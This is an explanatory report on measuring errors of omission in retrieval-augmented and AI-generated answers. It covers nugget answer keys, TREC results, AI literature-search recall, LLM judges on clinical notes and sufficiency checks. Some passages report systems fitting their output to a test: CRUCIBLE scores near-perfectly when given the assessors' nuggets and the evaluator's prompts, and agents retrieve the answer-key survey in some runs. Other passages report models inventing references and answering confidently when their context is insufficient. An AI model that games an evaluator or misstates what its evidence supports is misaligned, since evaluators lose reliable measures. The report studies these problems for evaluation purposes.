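The experts also need rules for what counts as evidence. Without them, a trial in children could end up in the answer key for a question about adults. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from meta-analyses, which are systematic reviews that combine the results of their studies statistically. About 50 annotators screened 34,375 articles from the Nature Portfolio journals and kept 422 whose full list of included studies they could read. For each one, they recorded which patients, treatments or exposures, comparisons and outcomes a study had to cover.

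Next, the experts turn the sources into single statements that an assessor can mark as present or absent. "The drug can damage the liver and is a second choice" should be split into two statements, because an answer might include only one of them. For a TREC collection of report requests, assessors read news articles in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and wrote 10 to 20 questions with correct answers for each request, without help from a language model. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, found no other public RAG test with an answer key made this way. The must-have statements of Kim et al. are a medical equivalent, though GPT-4o extracted some of them.

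The experts then grade each fact, either as vital or okay or with a number for the harm its absence could do, as in NOHARM. At least two of them should do this independently, so that they can measure how far they agree. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the share of items on which the experts agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

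Two experts who agree on 85% of the facts, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.7. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) found similar kappas among three heart-rhythm specialists: 0.72 for whether a paper was relevant and 0.70 for whether it was among the most important. The specialists didn't know which search tool or review had supplied each paper.

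Finally, the key needs a date, so that nobody penalizes an answer for omitting a trial published later. For a key based on a review, this should be the date of the review's last search. The review's publication date can be much later, and the review can't include studies that appeared in between.

### Matching and scoring

The assessor labels each required fact as supported, partly supported or absent. The assessor matches by meaning, so the answer can use different words. In the drug example, "it can harm the liver" fully states the warning, while "it has some side effects" states it partly at best.

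Under strict scoring, only full support counts. Plain and weighted coverage otherwise work as described above, while vital coverage counts only the set $V$ of vital facts. If $p_i$ is 1 when the answer fully states fact $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{vital coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in V}p_i}{|V|}$$

Suppose the experts grade every fact in the drug example as vital except the dose, and also weight each fact by the harm its absence could do:

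| Required fact | Grade | Severity weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial showed a benefit | Vital | 1 | Yes |
| Standard dose | Okay | 1 | Yes |
| A later trial found no benefit | Vital | 3 | No |
| Warning about liver damage | Vital | 3 | No |
| The guideline makes the drug a second choice | Vital | 2 | No |

Plain coverage is still 2/5, or 0.4. Vital coverage is only 1/4, because the dose no longer counts. Weighted coverage is 2/10, or 0.2.

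The weights matter most when a developer has to choose what to fix. Adding either the guideline or the liver warning would raise vital coverage to 2/4, but weighted coverage would rise to 4/10 with the guideline and 5/10 with the warning. A weighted average can still hide a dangerous gap. An answer that omitted only the liver warning would score 7/10, so an auditor should also report which vital facts are missing.

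Strict scoring is safer for warnings. If a partial match earned half credit, a vague mention of side effects would raise weighted coverage from 2/10 to 3.5/10, but a patient with liver disease would still not know to avoid the drug.

### From hand-made nuggets to AutoNuggetizer

TREC's question-answering track introduced this method in 2003 for questions that ask for a definition. An assessor read the relevant documents, listed the nuggets and graded each one vital or okay, then read every system's answer and noted which nuggets it contained. Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman tried to automate the evaluation in 2005. A year later they proposed combining the votes of several assessors, which gives finer grades than vital and okay.

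*The Great Nugget Recall* describes AutoNuggetizer, which the organisers of the 2024 RAG track built to do the whole job with language models:

1. A tool called UMBRELA judges which documents are relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads those documents and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets.
3. GPT-4o grades each nugget as vital or okay, and the software keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer.

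One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The vital nuggets included the facts that rulers captured slaves and sold them to Europeans, and that they exchanged slaves for firearms. GPT-4o labeled a sample answer as fully stating the first and partly stating the second.

To test the method, NIST assessors did the work by hand for 45 submissions on 56 questions. For 36 questions they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. For all 56 questions, they matched the nuggets to the answers without help from a language model.

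The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the submissions using Kendall's tau. For $n$ submissions, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is $(1+\tau)/2$. For strict vital coverage averaged over all questions, tau was 0.887 when assessors had edited the drafts, so the human and automatic rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. When assessors had written the nuggets themselves, tau was 0.727, and the rankings agreed on about 86% of pairs.

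The smaller number of questions explains part of this difference, because tau was also lower (0.826) for a subset of 20 questions with edited nuggets. The rest may come from anchoring. Assessors who start from a machine's draft tend to produce a list that resembles it, which makes the machine look more accurate. The result for hand-written nuggets therefore better indicates how the automatic score would compare with an independent key.

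Agreement was much weaker on single questions. Average tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 depending on the score and the type of nuggets, or agreement on roughly 68% to 77% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A typical question with edited nuggets had only eight or nine vital ones, so a single disputed match changes a score by more than 10 points. Such errors partly cancel out over many questions, so a developer can use the automatic score to choose between two systems, but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether one answer about a drug is complete.

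Automating only the matching worked better. With nuggets that the assessors had edited, average tau on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66, which means that agreement on the order of pairs rose from about 75% to 83%. This suggests having experts write the key once and using a language model to compare it with as many answers as needed.

### Later results from TREC

The 2025 track used longer requests of two or three sentences, which a language model wrote from groups of related searches. Upadhyay and colleagues report results for the 22 requests that NIST assessors examined. When assessors did the matching, the best submission fully stated 39% of the vital nuggets.

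That doesn't mean 61% of the decisive evidence was missing, because a nugget can be vital without being decisive. For a request about the role of sport in society, one vital nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. It belongs in a good overview, but few readers would decide anything differently without it. The 400-word limit also forced systems to leave things out.

The track's results confirmed that people should stay involved in making the answer key. Automatic scores agreed least with fully human ones when language models selected the relevant documents, wrote the nuggets and did the matching. Agreement was higher when people judged which documents were relevant, and highest when only the matching was automatic.

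Scores also depend on who does the matching. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. Given the same edited nuggets, it marked 27% as fully supported and the assessors marked 36%, mainly because GPT-4o chose "partly supported" almost three times as often. In 2025, automatic matching gave higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 submissions they matched by hand, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the organisers had switched to a newer model, GPT-4.1, and the requests were also different. A coverage figure of 40% therefore means little unless the evaluator states who or what did the matching and has checked a sample against human labels.

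Upadhyay and colleagues also measured how many subtopics of each request an answer covered. The best submission reached 70%, above its 39% for vital nuggets, because one fully stated nugget is enough to cover a subtopic. This measure is too lenient for finding errors of omission, since an answer to the drug question could cover the subtopic "safety" by mentioning nausea while leaving out the liver warning.

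### Does grading by importance help?

Plain coverage falls less than vital coverage when an answer omits the most important fact. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key information from answers to single-answer questions, plain coverage fell from 27.7% to 19.1%. The drop in vital coverage described above was almost three times as large.

For open-ended questions, vital coverage fell by only 11 percentage points, from 40.9% to 29.9%, partly because these questions have long lists of vital facts. Missing one vital fact out of three, the average for single-answer questions, lowers the score by a third, while missing one out of ten lowers it by a tenth. When experts label almost everything as vital, the measure therefore becomes less sensitive to each omission.

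Deciding what is vital is also harder for open-ended questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography.

The researchers also tried ranking the facts and reducing the weight by an equal step from each fact to the next. They left this out of their main proposal because it assumes that every fact matters more than the one below it. In the drug example, the later trial and the liver warning both have a weight of 3, but this ranking would put one below the other.

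### Comparing AI searches with systematic reviews

A published systematic review lists the studies it included. An evaluator can use this list as an answer key by giving an AI tool the review's question and counting how many of the listed studies the tool finds.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit Pro, a commercial research assistant, against four published reviews. Di Febo and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 against four reviews of cardiac resynchronisation, a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) tested an agent that automates meta-analysis against a single published meta-analysis. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, asked seven deep-research agents to find the papers cited in 72 surveys of language-model research.

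| Tool | Answer key | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit Pro | Review of drugs used in fertility treatment | 69.2% |
| Elicit Pro | Review of breast reconstruction | 35.6% |
| Elicit Pro | Review of vaping harms | 27.6% |
| Elicit Pro | Review of physical activity programmes | 25.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 59 studies from four heart reviews | 42% |
| AutoSynthesis | Seven studies from one meta-analysis | 71.4% |
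| o3, the best of seven agents | 72 surveys of language-model research | 20.9% |

The original searches for the four reviews in the Elicit test found 94.5% of the eligible studies on average, while Elicit found 39.5%. But the reviewers had to screen almost 12,000 records, while Elicit returned 191, of which about two in five were eligible. A researcher who wants a quick introduction might prefer the shorter list, but it is a poor basis for deciding that no contrary trial exists.

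Lau and Golder counted 125 studies in the published reviews that Elicit missed. It never found 91 of them and screened out the other 34. Of the 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches, so most of the losses came from ranking rather than gaps in the index. Elicit passes only the 500 highest-ranked papers to its screening step. In one case, it rejected a study that met every criterion because the study scored exactly 4.8 and the cut-off required a higher score. Lau and Golder ran these searches in February and March 2025, so current versions may do better.

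ChatGPT-5 scored much higher on precision than on recall. In the main comparison, its typical list of about ten references was 90% relevant, the best result of the five tools. When the researchers asked it for as many clinical studies as each review contained, it found 25 of the 59. Ten of the references it gave didn't exist, and all ten came after the eleventh place in a list. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a study of searches about dental implants, also lists papers that ChatGPT invented.

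A missed study is an error of omission only if it is relevant. The specialists rated 42 of the 59 studies as relevant, and ChatGPT-5 found 24 of them (57%). It did even better on the 19 they considered most important, finding 12 (63%). The seven it missed are more worrying than its other misses, because an answer based on its list would lack some of the most important studies.

Missing four-fifths of the citations in a survey, as o3 did, is less serious than missing four-fifths of the trials in a systematic review. Surveys cite papers for many reasons, including background and courtesy, and their authors don't necessarily search by a fixed method. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1% of the citations, but these agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

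AutoSynthesis did well, but with only seven studies, each one counts for 14 percentage points. It missed one study in the search and another because it couldn't get the full text. Its corrected count, which allowed for differences between the two sets of studies, was six of the seven.

A reader can't tell from recall alone whether the missing studies would have changed a review's conclusion. For a meta-analysis, a researcher could check by recalculating the combined result without them. The result might not change without three small trials that agree with the rest, but losing the one large trial that found no benefit could reverse the advice.

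### Gaps in the key

Evaluators often build the evidence set by pooling, which means collecting the top results from several search systems and having experts judge only those. This saves a lot of reading, but the experts never see any fact that every system missed. The evidence set then omits that fact, so an answer without it looks complete. Contrary studies and warnings are especially likely to be missed, because many retrievers rank them low for the same reasons.

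Di Febo and colleagues pooled the results of five search tools with the 59 studies from the published reviews. Twenty-six of those studies appeared in none of the tools' main searches, so an answer key made only from the search results would have lacked 44% of them. The specialists could not add papers of their own, so any study that both the tools and the reviews had missed stayed out of the key. The researchers acknowledge that letting the tools contribute to the key may have biased the comparison.

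Published reviews have gaps too. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the four reviews had missed, including four fertility trials in neither of the two main medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase. The 94.5% for the original searches accounts only for the missed studies that Elicit found, so the true figure may be lower.

Technical problems can keep even known studies out of the answer key. Xie and colleagues' key includes only studies whose titles they could match to a PubMed record. In the test set, they matched an average of 67.7% of the titles listed in each review. A system that finds an unmatched study gets no credit for it, and its precision falls as if it had made a mistake.

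An evaluator can reduce these gaps by combining reviews, guidelines and labels with pooled results, and by letting experts add facts from their own knowledge. If an answer states something important that is not in the key, the experts should examine it and correct the key if necessary. A full audit also includes an estimate of how much the combined sources still miss.

### Disagreement and ageing

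Experts can disagree about a fact's grade even when they agree that it is true. In the drug example, a second expert might consider the dose vital as well. Vital coverage would then rise from 1/4 to 2/5 without any change to the answer. An evaluator can calculate the score with each expert's grades and report the range. If one system scores higher than another with every expert's grades, the disagreement doesn't affect which of the two systems to choose.

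At TREC in 2024, the assessor who wrote or edited the nuggets for a question also matched them with the answers. This keeps the interpretation consistent but hides disagreement between assessors. *The Great Nugget Recall* therefore can't establish whether GPT-4o differed from an assessor more than a second assessor would have.

Keys also go out of date. If experts had written the key for the drug question before the later trial appeared, nobody would notice that the answer left the trial out. A key with a fixed date is fair for comparing systems on past evidence, but experts have to update it before using it to judge a live product. An old key can also lower the score of a better answer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, only papers published before a survey could count as correct, so an agent that cited a newer paper lost precision.

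The system being tested may also have access to a public answer key. A model may have learned a published review during training, which is why Lau and Golder chose very recent ones. A tool with web access can find the review and copy its reference list. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents retrieved the survey that served as the answer key in 119 of 504 runs. Their recall was still low, so most evidently didn't use it, but a more capable agent could.

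### Systems that write from nuggets

Some RAG systems now make their own list of nuggets before they write. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CRUCIBLE. It turns retrieved documents into short questions with answers, merges the duplicates and keeps the best 20. It then searches the documents for a passage that answers each question, and writes one sentence with one citation per question.

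CRUCIBLE plans what to cover before writing, which is a plausible way to reduce omissions. On the TREC collection with hand-written nuggets, it covered 58.4% of them. BulletPoints, one of the best systems from the original competition, covered 50.8%, and GPT-Researcher, a simpler research agent, covered 17.7%. All three used the same retriever and language model.

However, a system built this way may score well because it resembles the test. CRUCIBLE's developers worked closely with the people who ran the track and built its automatic evaluator, AutoARGUE. AutoARGUE uses the same kind of question-and-answer nuggets as CRUCIBLE, and both ran on Llama 3.3 70B in these tests. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, CRUCIBLE generated a question that exactly matched one of the assessors' questions: how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

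In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues measured how much a system could gain from knowing more about the test. They gave CRUCIBLE the assessors' nuggets in place of its own, and coverage rose by between 44% and 59%. When they also used the evaluator's own prompts to discard sentences it would reject, coverage and citation support both reached 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers then compared the ordinary system's report on one request with the report from the version with inside knowledge, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One pair of reports is very little evidence, but a nearly perfect score should have produced a clearer difference.

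CRUCIBLE's ordinary result did not depend on such leaks. The assessors wrote their nuggets without a language model, so any overlap came from both lists covering the same subject. The fairest comparison is with BulletPoints, which CRUCIBLE's developers also built for this track, and CRUCIBLE leads it by only 7.6 percentage points. The risk is greater when a language model drafts the answer key, because a system that plans its answers with a similar model is likely to choose many of the same facts.

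Results from TREC 2025 suggest that it is harder to score well with human assessors than with an automatic evaluator. In one track, which used AutoARGUE, filtering sentences with the evaluator's prompts raised CRUCIBLE's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In another, where people checked the citations, versions of CRUCIBLE scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

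Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system without access to the key or the evaluator's prompts. A company that tests its own product can do something similar by keeping the key away from the team that tunes the system and using a different language model for the matching. The company also shouldn't use nuggets the system generated for its own use, because they leave out whatever its retriever missed.

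## Can omissions be detected without an answer key?

Experts can't write an answer key for every question users ask, so operators who want to monitor live answers need another method. Software can detect some omissions without a key by first listing what the answer might lack, based on either the source text or a further search. In the most careful test so far, on medical notes, the best such method found just over a third of the incomplete notes and raised few false alarms.

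### Nothing to point at

A checker can compare a false claim with the sources, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) is a benchmark of critical information that models drop because of a user's stored preferences. It points out that a user can't tell a dropped item from one that was never relevant.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) formalizes this difficulty. Let $S^*$ be the set of items that belong in an answer and $\hat S$ the set that the answer contains. The errors of commission are $\hat S\setminus S^*$, the items the answer shouldn't contain, and the errors of omission are $S^*\setminus\hat S$. A reviewer can ask whether an item belongs only if they can name it. If one version of the invented drug damages the liver and another doesn't, a reviewer who never asks about the liver gets the same replies for both, so no amount of reviewing will reveal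 that the warning is missing. Repeated review raises precision by removing wrong items but leaves recall unchanged.

Outside information can help a reviewer detect omissions. For example, a reviewer who knows that a complete answer has five facts can tell that an answer with only two is incomplete, but not which three are missing.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, then asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. These were very easy conditions for finding omissions, since a simple program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two texts.

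The table gives F1 scores, and its last row comes from a later test:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2026 rerun) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |

The models found inserted lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. With deletions, the same models scored 30.2 to 73.5 on poems and 29.0 to 35.7 on code. The average gap was about 57 points, though part of it may be because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem.

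The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on the text in its context. For each token it processes, the model computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_i$ for every token $i$ it can draw on. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, the weight on token $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

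Attention weights add up to 1 over the tokens that are present. A deleted line has no keys in the edited copy, so nothing marks where it was.

To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put a short marker wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look and how many lines are missing, which would help any reader.

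The rerun in the table comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal for describing machine-learning tests in a standard format. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly perfect on poems and sequences. On code it found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing, so its precision was 28.8%. The researchers' first attempt scored much lower, and they got these scores only after splitting the work into batches and repeating the batches that failed basic checks.

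Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models. Neither shows how the leading models of late 2026 would do, but they probably no longer have serious trouble detecting plain deletions. Auditing RAG answers is harder because there is no complete original to compare with the answer, and the missing fact could have been worded in any way.

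### LLM judges and missing facts

Clinical notes are a more realistic test. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" that write a note from the recording of a consultation, and vendors check the notes with an LLM judge. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Sebastian Fox and three colleagues measured whether such judges detect omissions in the notes. They build commercial evaluation tools at Composo, and one of the methods they recommend is their own design, so they have an interest in the result. However, they have published their data, prompts and judgements.

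The researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so the notes were not a reliable answer key. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the first collection, including minor ones. Some notes also presented uncertain statements as certain. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

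The standard was strict, and a good short note can leave out some of what a patient said, so the 98 clinicians didn't necessarily all write bad notes. But their notes make a poor answer key, because an evaluator who relied on them would miss any fact the clinician had also left out.

The researchers therefore built their key from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each transcript, three further model checks audited the list, and the researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note. They tested the method on consultations whose facts human authors had already written down. For the consultations whose lists passed the audit, it recovered 646 of 650 facts.

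They then paired each repaired note with copies that contained one known error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 have a deleted fact and 202 have an added or altered one. Deletion was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

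Fox and colleagues tested eight simple judges, which differed in three ways. The judge checked either accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, it gave either a verdict or a score out of 10, and it judged each note either once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin. For $n$ pairs, with $W$ in the right order and $T$ ties,

$$\text{paired discrimination}=\frac{W+T/2}{n}$$

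The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A coin flip would score 0.5. Two of the designs showed the same difference when run on a Gemini model instead of the original GPT model.

Even these scores overstate how well the judges would work in practice, because a real user has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One judge that gave verdicts flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32.1% of the clean ones.

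Asking eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.036 on average. Rewording the prompt did little more. The judge that Composo uses in its own product was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line changed its score from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling it to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. Automatic prompt-rewriting software found versions that seemed better, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

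### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without access to the note.
2. Another model call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. For each fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
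4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of those that didn't. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

A cheaper method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, which cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. The prompt-rewriting software had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason before answering. It then flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. A flagged note gets only a score below 10, with no explanation. On critical omissions alone, the single prompt caught 58.9% and the pipeline 39.7%.

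Judging each fact separately helps more than giving the judge a list. When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one score for the whole note, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length without a list raised discrimination to 0.670. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

The final decision to flag a note also has to be based on individual facts rather than an average. In a smaller test, the average share of facts present was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

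Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the pipeline's rates, it would flag 74 of those and 19 of the 700 complete notes, so about four in five flags would be correct. But 226 of the 907 unflagged notes, or 25%, would still be incomplete, compared with 30% of all notes before the check. A flag is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a note is complete.

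Both methods did even worse on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, with the pipeline's false alarm rate rising to 22.4% and the single prompt's to 44.2%. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the notes that counted as clean had only passed an earlier review. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone who adopts such a method therefore has to set the cut-off using their own documents.

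The pipeline caught none of the 57 cases in which the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere, and the single prompt caught four. These misses are less serious than the others because someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

People may not be much better at catching omissions. In an experiment the researchers cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions. But they caught factual errors at about the same rate, so they didn't share the judges' particular weakness with omissions. In the researchers' own check, one of the authors, a doctor who didn't know which method had produced which verdict, sided with the pipeline over the best simple judge on all ten disputed notes.

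A scribe can only omit from a note what is in the transcript, so an allergy that nobody mentioned doesn't count as an omission. The nearest equivalent to the transcript in RAG is the retrieved context. Checking an answer against that context fact by fact can reveal what the generator dropped, but not a trial that the retriever never found. The same check can't be run against the published literature, because nobody can list everything in it.

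### Comparing an answer with its sources

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) presents three tools for this kind of comparison. Each takes a question, an answer and a set of source texts, and sorts the relevant facts in the sources into those the answer covers and those it omits. The score is the share of relevant facts that the answer covers.

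The most elaborate tool breaks the answer and the sources into single statements and discards irrelevant ones. For each remaining source statement, it uses a language model to check whether any statement in the answer implies it. It also compares the source statements with one another to find duplicates. For $a$ answer statements and $b$ source statements, this takes $2ab+b(b-1)$ comparisons, or 3,450 when $a=10$ and $b=50$.

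Another tool turns the texts into questions. It answers each question from the generated answer and separately from each source, then compares the results. This needs fewer comparisons and keeps more of the surrounding text in view. The simplest tool gives everything to a language model at once and prompts it to list the covered and missing facts.

The researchers tested the tools on two collections of conflicting texts, where they knew which texts each answer reflected. They also checked 50 outputs by hand:

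| Tool | Outputs with no errors |
|---|---|
| Statement by statement | 48% |
| Question and answer | 66% |
| Single request | 88% |

The single request did best despite its simplicity, but its results depended more on which language model ran it. On long texts, it sometimes reported a fact as missing when the answer had only worded it differently, a mistake the question-and-answer tool largely avoided.

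Simple judges in the clinical study did worse, performing close to chance, probably because they gave only one verdict or score for the whole note. Dejl and colleagues asked the model to list the covered and missing facts, which made it go through the sources item by item. The omissions in their tests were also larger, since an answer often left out a whole side of a contradiction. The tools are therefore promising for finding contrary evidence that a generator received but omitted.

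The two tools' scores are hard to interpret on their own, however. The researchers asked five open-weight models to write comprehensive answers to 500 questions from Reddit, using three web pages for each. The most complete model scored 0.71 with the question-and-answer tool and 0.83 with the single request. Both tools ranked the same models first and last, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for judging whether a score of 0.8 is good enough.

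The relevance filter can also hide omissions. If the filtering model underrates a liver warning because the patient asked only about benefits, the two more elaborate tools will never count the warning as missing. All three tools assume that the source texts are reliable and contain every important fact. A falsehood planted in the sources would lower the score of an answer that rightly left it out.

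### Can the context answer the question at all?

A sufficiency check looks for missing evidence before the generator writes. A model judges whether the context is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the system can search again, decline to answer, or say what it couldn't find. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes a scheme by Hailey Joren and colleagues that classifies contexts as sufficient or insufficient, counting partly sufficient ones as insufficient. They found that models often answered even when the context was insufficient.

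Checking whether the retrieved context answers the question has one main weakness for detecting omissions, which is that an incomplete context can look complete. If the retriever found only the trial that showed a benefit, a model could reasonably conclude that the context answers "does this drug work?" because nothing in the question or the passages shows that a later trial exists. The check works when the context leaves part of the question unanswered, but it fails when a one-sided context answers the whole question.

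A fixed list of topics would make the check stricter. For any question about a drug, the system could require evidence on benefits, harms, people who should avoid the drug, alternatives and current guidelines. An empty category would show that something may be missing, but not what it is. But the list would not reveal a missing trial in a category that already contained another trial.

The system also has to act on the result. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models can recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. That study concerned questions with missing details, not missing documents, but it suggests checking sufficiency in a separate step whose result the generator can't override.

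For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, independent researcher Vahid Mohammadi ran a small pilot using three-part questions and context that covered only some of the parts. One question was whether someone moving to the UK must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the payment covers their family. In one version, the context covered the surcharge and the family but not whether healthcare is free after paying, which made it tempting to conclude that it would be free for everyone.

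The pilot had 30 such cases, and two small models answered each one five times. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to use only the material and point out any part it didn't cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%. However, Llama then withheld an answer to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

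Most of the remaining errors were lost qualifiers. For example, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model simply answered "No" when asked whether they were allowed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's added unsupported claims, including these. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found such claims in 17% and 19%. In the runs without the added instruction, whether Haiku was better than Llama overall depended on which model was the judge.

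Mohammadi also tried the RAGAS groundedness score on 20 responses that he had labelled by hand, 15 of which contained an unsupported claim. RAGAS gave all 20 less than full marks, and no cut-off separated those 15 from the other five. One reason is that it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A developer who used the score as a target would therefore penalise a system for admitting a gap, even though readers need that admission.

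The pilot's own scoring has the opposite fault for this purpose, because it counts silence about an uncovered part as correct, just like an explicit warning. *Remembered as Brief* records separately whether an answer lacks a critical item and whether it signals that something is missing. A sufficiency check is most useful if it turns silent omissions into visible ones, so an evaluator should also score whether the answer signals the omission.

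### Searching again

These checks work only with the texts they receive, so they cannot find evidence that the retriever missed, but another search can. It also avoids the problem in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, because each new document gives the reviewer a specific item to ask about. Few controlled studies have measured how many omissions such searches catch, so the case for the following methods rests mostly on reasoning and on related results from earlier sections.

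One method is to split the question into parts and search for each separately. "Does this drug suit me?" could become searches for trials of the drug, its side effects, the people who should avoid it, its alternatives and the latest guideline. A passage about liver disease that ranks low for the original question may rank first for "who should avoid this drug". This method also depends on someone, or some model, thinking of the right parts. A fixed template for each type of question is safer than having a model generate the parts, because a model that omits harms from its answer may also omit them from its searches.

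Another method is to search for the opposite of the answer's conclusion. If the answer states that the drug prevents strokes, a counter-query could look for trials in which it failed to prevent them or made them more common. An opposing query wasn't enough by itself in the TREC contradiction task, so the system should also fetch many more documents than usual and have a language model compare each one with the conclusion.

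An empty result needs careful interpretation. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that contrary evidence exists in the collection, and $r$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that such evidence exists falls to

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a contrary study exists. If a search that would find such a study 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%, so an empty result is almost no evidence that the study doesn't exist. A developer can estimate this success rate, $r$, by running the same counter-queries on questions for which experts already know of a contrary study.

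An auditor can look for omissions without guessing what is missing by running the same question through two independent search methods and examining the documents that only one of them found. If each method misses 30% of the relevant documents, the share that both miss is 9% when their failures are unrelated, but 30% when they fail on the same documents.

Two embedding models with similar training are likely to share faults, such as ranking long documents too low. Keyword search and dense search make a better pair, and following the references in a recent review can find documents without matching them to the question. Under suitable assumptions, the overlap between searches can also be used to estimate how many documents they all missed.

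Most of the new documents won't show an error of omission, whichever method produces them. They may repeat what the answer already states or concern a different group of patients. For each document, the auditor should check whether the answer already contains the finding and, if not, whether the finding is decisive. A language model can do the initial sorting, since these are specific questions about a document it has been given, but an expert in the subject should confirm the serious cases.

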